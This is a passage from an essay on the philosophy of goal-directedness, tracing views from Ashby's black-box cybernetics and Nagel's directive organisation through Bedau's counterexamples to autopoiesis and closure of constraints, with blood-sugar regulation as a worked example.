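A numerical check shows that the behaviour is the same. System A starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Its next values are ½ and 1½, whose difference is −1 and whose sum is 2. System B starts at *u* = 1 and *v* = 1 and also goes to −1 and 2. One step later, A is at 3½ and 2½, and B is at 1 and 6, which are again the difference and sum of A's values. Changing dials loses no information, because *x* is always half of *u* + *v* and *y* is half of *v* − *u*.

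System A does not look much like a goal-seeker, because *u* keeps changing sign forever unless it starts at zero. But the same substitution works on the two quantities that each become half the other's present value. At each step their difference is multiplied by −½ and their sum by ½, so each shrinks to zero independently of the other. The system comes to rest in the same place under either description, although only one of them contains feedback.

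Ashby set his readers an exercise on which properties can change when someone renames a system's states. The answer follows from what the chapter says about renaming. The number of resting states, repeating cycles and basins (sets of states that all lead to the same resting state or cycle) depends only on which state follows which, so renaming can't alter it. Whether there is feedback, and whether the system divides into unconnected parts, depends on how the experimenter splits each state into variables. Renaming or rescaling each dial separately preserves the pattern of effects between dials, but mixing the dials, as *u* and *v* do, can destroy it.

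Ashby pointed out that recording *u* and *v* takes more than new labels, since some apparatus must take in *x* and *y* and put out their difference and sum. A critic might therefore say that *u* and *v* are artificial and that *x* and *y* are the real variables, but when the box is sealed, nobody outside knows which side of the casing that apparatus is on. A manufacturer could build system B from two unconnected parts and fit it with an output stage that displays half of *u* + *v* and half of *v* − *u*. The experimenter would correctly find feedback between the dials, although there would be none between the working parts. Or the manufacturer could build system A and display only the difference and the sum, and the experimenter would miss the feedback between the working parts.

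The pattern of effects between dials does not determine the wiring either. Ashby noted that if tests show that *x* affects *y* and not the other way round, infinitely many internal mechanisms could be responsible. The pattern also depends on the kind of test. A radio set has one pattern of connections when tested electrically and another when tested mechanically. An insulator, for example, holds two parts firmly together mechanically but separates them electrically. Ashby wrote in his journal in 1954 that "connexion" depends on the operations used to study it. The following year he added that psychological and anatomical patterns will usually differ, and referred to the section of his book that contains systems A and B. If he was right, a psychologist who finds a loop between an animal's hunger and its eating should not expect an anatomist to find a loop of the same shape in its nerves.

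This is awkward for the view that purpose is intrinsic to a thing and consists in behaviour guided by negative feedback. On Nahas's reading of the 1943 paper, outside observers can find this feedback in the thing's inputs and outputs. But whether they find it depends on which inputs and outputs they have chosen.

The window test still has some value, because the two heaters have different tables once an open window is among the inputs, and no renaming will make them the same. The test shows that F's room recovers from an open window, but not that the recovery depends on a signal from the room's temperature. An engineer could get the same recovery without that signal by giving heater S a sensor on every window and having it add the right amount of heat for each.

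### What the observer cannot see

So far the dials have shown the whole state of the box. When some dials are missing, the box can seem to acquire new powers. Ashby compared this to conjuring, which looks miraculous only because the audience can't see all the variables that matter. A theorem of Edward Moore's also bears on the case of missing dials.

His main example is memory. A box has a visible part that twitches and a hidden part that doesn't, and both receive the same input. The visible part twitches when the input is α and the hidden part is in a certain state, which occurs only if the input was μ one step earlier. An observer who can see both parts can predict every twitch from the present state of the box and its input. An observer who can see only the visible part finds that the same input and visible state sometimes produce a twitch and sometimes don't. He can still predict the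 twitches if he also looks at the previous input, because the part twitches whenever α follows μ, and so he concludes that the box remembers μ.

Ashby thought the two observers needn't argue, because they are describing different systems, one that includes the hidden part and one that leaves it out. He told a similar story about visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The visitor can't explain this until the friend says that a car ran over the dog six months ago. Ashby warned against concluding that the dog "has" memory the way it might have a patch of black hair. He thought that anyone who appeals to a memory is admitting that they can't observe the whole system.

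Ashby may have pushed this too far. Whether an observer needs to mention the accident does depend on what he can see. But if Ashby's account of the dog is right, the accident left a trace in the dog that is there whether or not anyone can observe it. Without that trace, knowing about the accident would not help anyone predict what the dog will do. Ashby himself called memory in the brain "only partly objective", which is consistent with such a trace existing.

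Ashby did not extend the argument to goals, but it may apply to them too. An observer who can read the setting on heater F's dial can predict what the heater will do from the dial and the thermometer. If the dial is hidden, the observer may infer the setting from the heater's behaviour and say that the heater is trying to keep the room at 20. The observer would then be using the idea of a goal to make up for a hidden part, as observers do with memory. As with the dog, this would not show that the goal exists only in the observer's mind, because the heater does have a dial and someone set it to 20.

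Observers can also disagree because some make finer distinctions than others. One of Ashby's examples has five states. States h and k alternate for ever, l and j alternate for ever, and m leads to l. An observer who can tell all five apart finds two cycles and no resting state. Another observer has an instrument that reads s when the box is at m and r when it is in any other state, so he sees the box go from s to r and stay there. Both reports are true, but if a goal is a resting state, only the observer with the cruder instrument has found one.

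But a grouping is acceptable only if the groups follow one another as predictably as the states of a machine. Ashby imagined another five-state machine, whose observer can't distinguish states a, b and c and calls them all P. P sometimes leads to P and sometimes leads elsewhere, depending on a difference the observer can't detect, so he has a good reason to look for better measurements. A large system usually has many acceptable groupings, however, and Ashby thought science was less immediately concerned with what a system "really" is than with fitting together the partial truths that different observers discover.

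### Goals as equilibria

Ashby (1952) had given his own view of goals four years earlier in *Design for a Brain*, where he observed that a stable system responds to every displacement with a movement that counteracts it. When a pendulum is pushed to one side, for example, a force draws it back toward the other. A medieval scientist would have said that the pendulum seeks the centre. Ashby was willing to call this goal-seeking, provided the term carried no metaphysical meaning.

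Ashby thought the same idea covered much more impressive behaviour. If someone keeps changing the setting of a thermostat, the temperature follows, as though each new setting were a goal. A radar-controlled searchlight follows an aircraft that swerves. An automatic anti-aircraft gun can use radar pulses from the aircraft and from its own bursting shells to bring the bursts closer to the target. Ashby said that nobody could tell such a gun from one with a human operator by its behaviour. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made much the same point two years before about the car chasing a man, but Ashby based his argument on stability, which even a pendulum has.

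On this account, a goal doesn't belong to any particular part. Ashby explained that to make a gas thermostat stable, a designer has to consider six links, from the effect of temperature on the size of a capsule to the effect of the flame on the capsule's temperature. The designer can fix five and still not know whether the device will hold a temperature or move further and further from it, because that depends on the sixth. Two unstable systems can even form a stable whole when joined.

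A goal doesn't quite belong to the whole object either. A square card balanced exactly on one edge is unstable if pushed at right angles to that edge, but in theory stable if pushed along it. Ashby concluded that people never study the stability of a physical body as such, only whether chosen variables stay within a chosen range.

An animal's survival depends on certain variables, which Ashby called its essential variables. A man will soon die if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. An experimenter could identify the essential variables without knowing any physiology, by changing each variable a good deal in members of the species and watching what follows. The animal soon recovers from some changes, but after others the disturbance grows until, as Ashby put it, the "machine" becomes something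 very different from what it was.

Ashby then defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. For example, the concentration of glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls too far, the adrenal glands make the liver release more glucose, and the animal becomes hungry. If it rises too far, the pancreas secretes insulin and the kidneys remove some of the excess. Learned behaviour can also be adaptive in this sense. A kitten that meets its first fire may sniff at it or walk straight into it. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire dies down and further away as it flares up, which keeps its skin at a comfortable temperature. Ashby preferred this definition to saying that an animal "responds correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" could only mean as the experimenter thinks it should.

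His definition still depends partly on the experimenter's judgement. A dead rat is also stable, since its pulse stays at zero and its temperature settles at that of the room. The definition excludes this equilibrium because it lies outside the physiological limits, and Ashby wrote that the limits are fixed once the experimenter has named the species. He could reply that the tests show objectively where recovery stops, but they show only that the animal ends up in one of two very different conditions, alive or dead. Both are stable, so one needs some other reason to call one of them the animal's goal.

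### The homeostat

The homeostat shows how much behaviour Ashby could get from stability. One part of the machine has four magnetic needles, which affect one another through electrical connections. The other part has a relay and four stepping switches. Each switch has 25 positions, and each position puts a different resistor into the connections. The relay has two states, so the second part has 2 × 25 × 25 × 25 × 25, or 781,250, states.

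The switches keep moving while the relay is energised, and Ashby connected the relay so that it stays energised until the needles are stable at the centre. If a disturbance sends the needles to the ends of their range and they stick there, the needles alone are in equilibrium, but the machine as a whole is not, because the switches are still changing the connections. They continue until they happen to reach connections that hold the needles at the centre, and then everything stops. Ashby described this as a power of veto over every equilibrium of the needles except a central one.

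Ashby chose the centre as the homeostat's goal when he wired up the relay, but he did not choose the resistors that would keep the needles there. Any switch positions that make the centre stable will do, so two homeostats could solve the same problem with different connections. Someone who watched only the needles would learn where they come to rest, but might never find out which connections held them there.

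The homeostat also helps to explain why Ashby wrote that the exact definition of feedback is "nowhere important". When each of four parts affects the other three, there are 20 loops: six between pairs, eight around groups of three and six around all four. Even someone who knew the properties of all 20 would not have complete information about the system. Ashby thought that feedback was a useful idea in simple cases but became artificial in complex ones. He cared more that richly connected systems can seek goals in complicated ways. The 1943 paper had reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour with feedback, which by his standard is the wrong criterion.

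Ashby judged intelligence by behaviour too. In the last chapter of the *Introduction*, he suggested that solving a problem is largely a matter of appropriate selection, such as finding the right word for an object or a good path for searching a field. If a talking black box persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems, he wrote, people could hardly deny that it was showing "the behavioral equivalent" of high intelligence. That phrase describes what the box does and leaves open whether intelligence itself requires anything more.

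### Goals as attractors

In 2023 Francis Heylighen, who conceived the free online edition of Ashby's *Introduction*, defended the closely related view that goals are attractors. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere in the surrounding region. It can be an oscillation as well as a resting state. Ashby observed that many thermostats never quite come to rest but settle into a small, regular oscillation.

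The results of chapter 6 give this view an advantage over one based on feedback. Renaming a box's states can remove feedback between its variables, but it can't change which states lead to which, so a box that always ends up at f will still end up there when f has a new name. When the variables are continuous, the new description must also keep neighbouring states close together, as *u* and *v* do. Attractors also account for plasticity and persistence. A system reaches the same end from many starting points because they all lie in one basin, and it recovers from a disturbance that doesn't push it out of the basin. The future doesn't have to act on the present, because each step depends only on the current state and input.

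The obvious objection is that attractors are too common, since even the marble in the bowl has one. Requiring the system to have a continuing supply of energy would exclude the marble but not burning petrol, which has plenty of energy. A defender of this requirement might cite Ashby's distinction between a cube at rest on a table, which has only a fixed amount of energy, and an engine with a governor, which has plenty available.

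Another difficulty is that a system can hardly fail to reach a goal of this sort. If a window stays open and cools both rooms by three degrees, heater F's room still has an attractor at 20, but heater S's room now has one at 17. Whenever the weather changes, S's room returns to 17 as reliably as it used to return to 20. If the goal is simply the attractor, S has acquired a new goal and is achieving it perfectly. Anyone who wanted a warm room would say that S was now failing, but they would have to base the figure of 20 on something other than where the room settles.

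## The view that goals need a certain causal structure

If a goal is the state that a system settles into, the marble in the bowl has a goal, and so does a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Both are plastic and persistent. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such cases the equilibrium problem. Ernest Nagel admitted that, without some further condition, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and he thought this would make the concept superfluous.

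Requiring more persistence or plasticity doesn't distinguish a system with goals from a marble in a bowl. A wider bowl returns the marble from more starting points and a deeper one returns it after harder pushes, but neither seems to give the marble a goal. Nagel and others therefore looked for a difference in how the parts of a system affect one another. Okasha quotes Nagel's phrase for this, "the organization of its parts".

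### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define this organisation in terms that would apply equally to people, plants and machines. He called it directive correlation. His definition has four variables, which heater S can illustrate.

| Variable | Meaning | Heater S when a cold front arrives |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | an earlier condition that affects both *E* and *R* | the strength of the front |
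| *E* | the circumstances at a certain time | the outdoor temperature |
| *R* | the system's response at that time | the heat that S adds |
| *G* | the later outcome | a room at 20 degrees |

Sommerhoff called *C* the "coenetic" variable, from a Greek word for "common". *R* is directively correlated with *E* if a different *C*, within some range, would have changed both of them so that the new response still brought about *G* in the new circumstances. The response to one value of *C* must also fail to bring about *G* in the circumstances produced by another. With a weak front, it is 12 degrees outside and S adds 8. With a strong one, it is 5 degrees and S adds 15. Both pairs add up to 20, but the mismatched pairs give 13 (5 + 8) and 27 (12 + 15).

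Heater S therefore passes, although the room has no effect on it. Heater F passes too, and it still passes if *C* is the opening of a window, because F then adds heat to make up for the draught. S fails that test. Directive correlation therefore doesn't require feedback, and a system can have it for one source of disturbance but not another.

An experimenter can check much of this without opening the casing. He can vary *C* and record the pairs, then swap the heater for one he controls by hand and confirm that mismatched pairs miss 20. But the definition also covers values of *C* that he never tries. Tugby notes that Sommerhoff's definition depends on what would happen if things were different, and shows how accounts of this kind can go wrong. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. Although the cat is waiting for a mouse, it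 isn't true that it would catch one if one appeared, because it would go for the salmon instead.

The natural fix is to ask what the cat would do if its relevant internal state stayed the same. But a record of behaviour doesn't identify that state, and Tugby thinks the fix fails anyway. He describes a bird of prey that tries to kill its prey but only ever wounds them, because they cast shadows that disorientate it. The bird's internal state can stay the same throughout, yet what it does and what it would do both suggest that its goal is to wound.

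The marble comes close to satisfying Sommerhoff's definition. Let *C* be a push, *E* the marble's distance from the bottom and *R* the force that draws it back. A harder push produces a greater distance and, in a suitably curved bowl, a greater force. The marble falls short because gravity and the shape of the bowl allow only one force at each distance, so force and distance can never be mismatched. Heater S, by contrast, could have added 8 degrees on a 5-degree day if someone had built it differently or cut its wire.

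### Nagel's independence condition and the governor

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel considers a system in some state *G* and the parts whose condition keeps it there. Suppose one part changes in a way that would take the system out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel calls the system "directively organized" if the other parts change so as to keep it in *G* or bring it back. He added a requirement, taken from Sommerhoff, that within certain limits any state of one part must be compatible with any state of the others at the same moment. He meant this to exclude pendulums and marbles.

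The condition seems to exclude thermostats too, since a working thermostat makes the amount of heating depend on the room temperature. Nagel answered with the example of the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up. Their movement narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine down. When the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, because no law of nature ties one to the other. When it is connected, speed and spread vary together, but only because of the linkage. Nagel considered the whole arrangement goal-directed towards a certain speed.

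On this account, a goal depends on a connection that could have been absent. If the engine and governor are sealed in one casing, an experimenter can find that the speed recovers when the load changes, but can't disconnect the governor's arms to see whether the engine's speed and the spread of the arms would then vary independently. If the linkage is outside the casing, the experimenter can disconnect it, but still needs to know which regularities are laws of nature and which come from how someone put the parts together.

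Nagel added that if the relation between the governor's behaviour and the engine's speed were a law of nature, nobody could still call the system goal-directed. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that the independence condition refers to *known* laws, and Nagel accepted this dependence on the current state of science. He had already pointed out in 1961 that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each had a natural place, and that better physics changed the classification. He also left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis in how the systems are organised.

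That is a large concession for someone who holds that goals depend on structure. It would be strange if a discovery in physics could take away an engine's goal without changing the engine. A defender would do better to say the discovery showed that the engine never had a goal, but then no one can be sure which systems have goals until physics is complete.

### Bedau's six conditions

Nagel's condition doesn't make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau worked through the possible readings and some further conditions a defender might try, six in all. He argued that each either admits something without a goal or excludes something with one.

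On the most straightforward reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes the marble and an ideal pendulum. But if the pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature, gravity and temperature both govern it, and they are independent. Or the pendulum could hang from a balloon, which rises and sinks with the air pressure and so changes the pull of gravity on the bob. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Bedau adds that most real pendulums satisfy the condition anyway, because things like air resistance vary independently of gravity. An experimenter can show that a box satisfies the condition by finding two separately adjustable inputs that both affect the output. Showing that a box doesn't satisfy it is harder, since a hidden variable may have stayed constant during the tests.

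Temperature and altitude don't push the bob back to the centre, so the defender might require two independent *restoring* forces. The system that regulates water in the blood has two, because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the centre. An experimenter often can't tell from inputs and outputs whether a system has two restoring forces, because the bob's movements reveal only the total pull. A box containing one spring behaves exactly like a box containing two springs side by side, each half as stiff. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need an input that affects only one spring.

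Gravity and the magnet do not work together, so one might require the restoring variables to be coordinated as well as independent. Bedau replies that this would exclude the blood system. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood, and neither directly controls the other. An experimenter with a separate reading for each organ could disturb one and see whether the other changed. An experimenter who could measure only the concentration could not distinguish two coordinated organs from two that respond to it separately.

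Requiring instead that the variables that disturb a system be independent of those that restore it would exclude all the pendulums, but also working systems with goals. The pull on a pendulum's bob depends on how far something has pushed it. Likewise, if a mammal drinks more water, its kidneys have to remove more. A system persists by matching its response to the disturbance, so no persistent system can meet the requirement. An observer can easily test for independence from outside the system. If heater F adds more heat when someone opens the window wider, its heating depends on the disturbance.

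In his final version, which responds to criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel makes an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. The governor passes, since only the linkage makes the arms match the speed. Bedau argues that the marble passes too. If someone shatters the bowl or cuts off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back, and the match between disturbance and restoring force disappears. So the match depended on the bowl's structure, just as the governor's depends on its linkage.

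This comparison isn't quite fair to Nagel. An unhitched governor still has arms, which can take any spread while the engine runs at any speed, whereas a shattered bowl has no restoring force left to vary. A defender could require that both variables remain free to vary after someone breaks the connection. That would exclude the marble, but it would not exclude two open tanks of water joined by a pipe. Their levels can vary independently when the pipe is closed, but when it is open they become equal again after someone pours water into one tank. Hardly anyone would say that the tanks have the goal of being level, so Bedau's conclusion still holds even if the bowl is not the best example. The condition also concerns what would happen if someone took the system apart, which nobody can establish for a sealed box unless one of the inputs happens to be something like a valve on the pipe.

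The last condition, which Bedau bases on work by Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by describing an absurdly complicated pendulum, which he says still has no goal. It hangs from a balloon, with a steel bob on a rubber band above an electromagnet. He couples it to a second pendulum, puts everything in a gravity-free chamber and powers the magnet from a distant waterfall. The temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the band, depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

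Much of this complexity lies outside any feedback loop, however, because the traffic affects the pull on the bob but the bob's position doesn't affect the traffic. In the governor, a change in the engine's speed moves the arms, which move the valve, which changes the flow of steam and so the speed again. A defender of the view could require an indirect route of this kind, from the disturbance through some separate part and back. Observing inputs and outputs would rarely reveal such a route. A delayed response is weak evidence of one, because a long chain of parts can act quickly and a single part can be slow.

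The failure of six conditions does not prove that a seventh would fail. Bedau knew this and referred readers to another of his papers for a general argument against any condition of this type.

### How clear is feedback?

On the mathematicians' definition of feedback, which Ashby preferred, a pendulum has feedback between its position and its momentum, and the two tanks have feedback because each level affects the other. Feedback in this sense does not require a route from the disturbance through a separate part and back, like the one in the governor. Someone who wants feedback to distinguish the governor from the tanks needs a narrower definition.

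That definition was still missing in 1970. In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had mainly attacked the 1943 paper's black-box assumptions and its use of the word "teleological". Both they and their opponents largely accepted feedback itself on intuitive grounds, and Wimsatt thought that so basic a concept needed closer examination. Ashby's systems A and B support him, because a change of dials removes the feedback but leaves the behaviour unchanged.

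According to Weinberger's *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), a common misunderstanding in biology, engineering and the study of causation is that the purpose of control is to keep a variable constant. The standard examples of feedback control don't keep it constant. Heater F, for instance, raises its output only after the room has dropped below 20. If some other device held the room at exactly 20, F would have no error to correct, so its control of the temperature would not show. A perfectly steady reading is therefore poor evidence of feedback, and an experimenter learns more from small deviations and what follows them.

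### Goals and what is good

Bedau thinks that pendulums and marbles have no goals because their behaviour brings no benefit, not because they lack a mechanism. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ like a marble in a bowl, and people who place a bowl and marble on a surface to measure the surface's stability. The marble moves as it always did, but its movement now contributes to a goal because it helps the creature to balance or the people to measure. Bedau rejects the objection that the goal comes from the complexity of the creature or the people, because a solar system with many planets, rings and moons can be very complex and contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

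Something is good for a thing, in Bedau's sense, only if the thing has interests that don't depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant, which can flourish or wither whether or not anybody cares about it. A continual flow of water also sustains the vortex above a bath's drain, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. He does not mean ethical value, and he thinks people can find out by investigation whether a plant is healthy.

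If Bedau is right, an investigator who wanted to show that a box has a goal would have to look outside it for someone or something that benefits. A complete record of the box's behaviour and a complete diagram of its insides would not be enough, because the marble in the organ and a marble in an ordinary bowl can match in both respects.

Bedau treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. He qualifies this by allowing that a system may have a goal if an appropriate person merely believed or intended that it would be of value. Without this qualification, a thermostat in an abandoned house would have no goal. A harder case is a weapon that persistently hunts people its maker never meant to harm, although nobody benefits from this or intended it. Bedau could say that the weapon still has its maker's goal and is failing to achieve it, but this would do little to help anyone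 predict where it will go next. Christopher Boorse had warned in 1976 against tying goals too closely to usefulness, reproductive fitness or the good.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) also holds that goals involve a standard, but its standard is success or failure in acting on the surroundings. Its main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injury. They respond to a short amino acid sequence in collagen, a protein that is exposed when a blood vessel is damaged. The sequence is normally a reliable marker of injury, but clotting can still go wrong. A clot may form where none is needed and block an artery, or fail to form when someone is bleeding.

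A marble that doesn't reach the bottom of its bowl has made no mistake in this sense, so the possibility of mistakes may distinguish the two cases. Hill and colleagues regard mistakes as observable and open to experiment. An experimenter could expose platelets to the marker without an injury and watch them respond. But to call the response a mistake, he would also have to know that clots are supposed to seal injuries, which he can't learn from the platelets' inputs and outputs alone.

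### Marbles as minimal cases

Bedau's opponents could instead accept that the marble has a goal, if only a minimal one. Ashby had accepted equilibria as goals. Nagel's account allows for degrees, because a system is more directively organised the wider the range of changes for which it can compensate. A marble returns to its place only while it is inside the bowl, whereas a homing missile can compensate for crosswinds and for a target that turns, climbs or speeds up. On this view, Bedau's pendulums are near the bottom of a scale, and there is no sharp boundary for the six conditions to mark.

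The scale is hard to construct. If it measures the size of the disturbance a system can recover from, a marble could rank above heater F, because a marble in a valley-sized bowl can recover from being pushed a mile, whereas F fails on any night too cold for its maximum output. Counting kinds of disturbance doesn't clearly help, because draughts, ovens and open windows all reach F as changes in one temperature, just as a finger, a gust and a tremor all reach the marble as pushes. Someone who thinks having goals is a matter of degree may have to admit that a simple thermostat is not far above a marble.

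Bedau also objects that if every equilibrium is a goal, a defective system has the wrong goal. Heater S's room settled at 17 when a window was open, so 17 would count as the heater's goal. Treating goals as a matter of degree doesn't answer this objection, because a system can return to the wrong state as persistently as to the right one.

Another reply questions the judgement that Bedau needs his readers to share at every step, that the new pendulum still has no goal. Okasha doubts that people know in advance which things are goal-directed. The usual examples range from embryos to engines and work in very different ways, and psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps the examples share only the reaction they produce in us. In that case, Bedau could not have found a structural condition that fits them all, and his failure to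 find one doesn't show that benefit is the missing condition. The judgement that a pendulum has no goal may also depend on knowing that it is a pendulum, since someone who saw only a dial returning to zero would not have that reason to deny that it had a goal.

Okasha thinks that goal-directedness can be an objective feature of the world only if its examples share something internal. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour, as when a system compares its present state with a stored one and acts on the difference. Bedau did not test this structural condition, which would exclude the marble and his pendulums. Philosophers disagree about whether a Watt governor contains such a state. The representation does not have to be conscious, but Okasha isn't sure that the idea covers cases such as a tadpole's growth into a frog.

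Experiments on behaviour can at least count against some hypotheses about what an animal represents. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours while hunting. They seem to follow a plan, because they appear to scan the route before setting out and they keep going when the prey is out of sight. But experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision.

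## The view that goals belong to self-maintaining systems

A guided missile can steer by comparing a stored image of its target with the view from its camera, so it would probably meet Okasha's condition. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that no such machine has a goal of its own, whatever its internal design.

Jonas (1953) argued that goals belong to self-maintaining systems in *A Critique of Cybernetics*, a reply to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. He accused them of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it, whereas an animal has purposes because it needs things. Feedback can link an eye to a muscle or a microphone to a rudder, but an animal chases its prey because it is hungry, and a description of the link omits the hunger. Jonas attributed the difference to the fact that an organism must stay active to exist,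 while a feedback machine still exists when it is switched off.

Jonas based this contrast on metabolism. Weber and Varela (2002) explain in *Life after Kant* that he held that an organism constantly replaces its matter and keeps its form only by doing so. Heater F keeps its form even when it is off. Someone can unplug it in spring, and in autumn the same metal will hold the room at 20 again. The contrast has exceptions, though. A dried tardigrade, an animal usually less than a millimetre long, can almost stop its metabolism for years and revive in water. A follower of Jonas could say that it has no goals while it is dry, but it still exists without working, as the unplugged heater does.

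### Systems that produce themselves

In Santiago in the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to find out what all living things have in common. They distinguished a system's organisation, the relations it must have to be the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the parts and relations that make up a particular example. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987) they illustrated this with a toilet cistern. Its organisation is the relation between a device that detects the water level and another that stops the inflow. Its structure might include a plastic float, but it would still be a toilet cistern if the float were wooden.

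Maturana and Varela called the organisation of living things autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce and break down components. These components continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

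The two biologists' original view, which they set out in the 1970s, was that living systems are purposeless, and that purpose belongs to the description of an observer who sees the organism in a wider context. In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward defend this position, which treats life as a natural phenomenon like any other, without goals.

Weber and Varela later took the opposite view, arguing that a system that produces itself has an identity it can lose, and that its most basic purpose is to maintain that identity. A second purpose follows, because things around the system matter to it according to whether they help or threaten it. Sucrose, for instance, is food only because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to maintain itself. Weber and Varela therefore called the purposes of living things intrinsic, and rejected the common view that biologists only talk *as if* organisms had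 them.

Why should a system that produces itself have the *purpose* of producing itself? Part of their answer comes from Jonas, who thought we know purpose from our own experience of striving to live and recognise it in other creatures, even in bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical. But people also see purpose where there is none, so this recognition is weak evidence unless something else supports it.

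In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela contrasted two ways of describing a system. One starts from the inputs and describes how the system turns them into outputs. The other starts from the system's closure, meaning the way its processes depend on one another, and treats outside events as disturbances whose effects depend on those processes. Varela thought both descriptions were legitimate and that the choice depended on what the investigator wanted to know. Ashby's table is a description of the first kind. It shows what a box will do next under each input, but not what keeps the box in working order.

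### Closure of constraints

Varela's successors have tried to define closure more exactly. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) defines a constraint as a material structure that makes a process possible by limiting its outcomes, and that the process leaves unchanged while it lasts. A pipe directs the flow of water without becoming part of it, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up. The time limit matters because pipes eventually corrode and enzymes eventually break down.

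Closure of constraints exists when such structures depend on one another for their existence. Some process has to produce or repair a constraint C′, and that process needs another constraint, C″. C″ in turn depends on C′, directly or through further constraints such as C‴. The heart's contractions, for example, circulate the blood that keeps the heart alive. The system still needs food and oxygen from outside, so "closure" does not mean isolation.

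Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, conclude that the goal of a self-maintaining system is to maintain the conditions for its own existence. The system exists because of the effects of its activity, so those effects help explain why the activity continues. A circle of causes alone does not give a system a goal. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea evaporates to form clouds, but the cycle does not produce the sun or the shape of the land, which control each step. Mossio and Bich would call this a chain of transformations with no goal. They trace their idea to Immanuel Kant, as does *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, which quotes Kant's description of a natural purpose as an "organised and self-organising being".

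The same idea can explain what individual parts are for. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define a part's function by its place in the closed network. The usual alternative defines a heart's function as whatever effect made natural selection favour hearts in the past. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, object that an accidental molecule-for-molecule copy of an animal would then have a heart with no function, although it pumped just as well. They add that the historical theory cannot explain why total heart failure is more serious than mild shortsightedness, since both are departures from what selection favoured. They instead consider how a failure affects the rest of the animal now, which someone can investigate without knowing the animal's ancestry.

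This view distinguishes Ashby's live rat from the dead one. Both are stable, but only the live rat does the work that keeps it in its condition. The view also distinguishes successful blood clots from failures. A clot that seals a cut preserves the circulation, which the bone marrow that produces platelets depends on. A clot that blocks an artery therefore fails by the body's own standard. Bedau said that goals need someone or something to benefit, and on this account the organism benefits.

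### Blood sugar

Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020), in *Glycemia Regulation*, compare closure with feedback by describing blood sugar control in both ways. The textbook feedback loop has five components. One sets the normal range, a sensor measures glucose, and a detector compares the measurement with the range. A controller converts the error into a signal, and an effector changes the glucose level. After a meal, beta cells in the pancreas release more insulin, which makes muscle and fat cells take up glucose and promotes its storage as glycogen. During a fast, alpha cells in the pancreas release more glucagon, and the liver turns glycogen back into glucose.

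Doctors use this model when they give a patient a dose of glucose and measure how well the body limits the rise in blood sugar. But the detector is hard to locate, and scientists dispute whether any particular part of the body records the normal range.

Bich and colleagues begin instead with seven processes that involve glucose and the structures that constrain them.

| Process | Main constraints |
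|---|---|
| Cells take up glucose | transporters in the cell membranes |
| The animal eats and digests carbohydrates | the digestive system and its enzymes |
| Cells break glucose down for energy | enzymes in the cells |
| Cells store glucose as glycogen | liver, muscle and fat cells |
| Cells turn glycogen back into glucose | the cells that store it, especially in the liver |
| The liver makes new glucose from other substances | liver cells |
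| Blood carries glucose round the body | the blood vessels |

The structures in the right-hand column all depend on the glucose supply they help control. The gut, for instance, absorbs glucose, and its cells need glucose to survive. Bich and colleagues call this mutual dependence first-order closure.

At this level the body can already absorb small changes. When more glucose reaches a muscle cell, the reactions that turn it into glycogen speed up, and the accumulating glycogen then slows them down. Larger changes require insulin and glucagon, which Bich and colleagues class as second-order constraints because they act on other constraints. When glucose enters a beta cell, the cell breaks it down and produces more ATP, a molecule that carries energy. The rise in ATP closes potassium channels in the membrane, which changes the voltage across it. Calcium channels then open, and small sacs fuse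 with the membrane and release insulin. Because the channels respond to the cell's energy and not to glucose directly, other things can influence them too. An animal that expects a meal may release insulin before any of the food reaches its blood.

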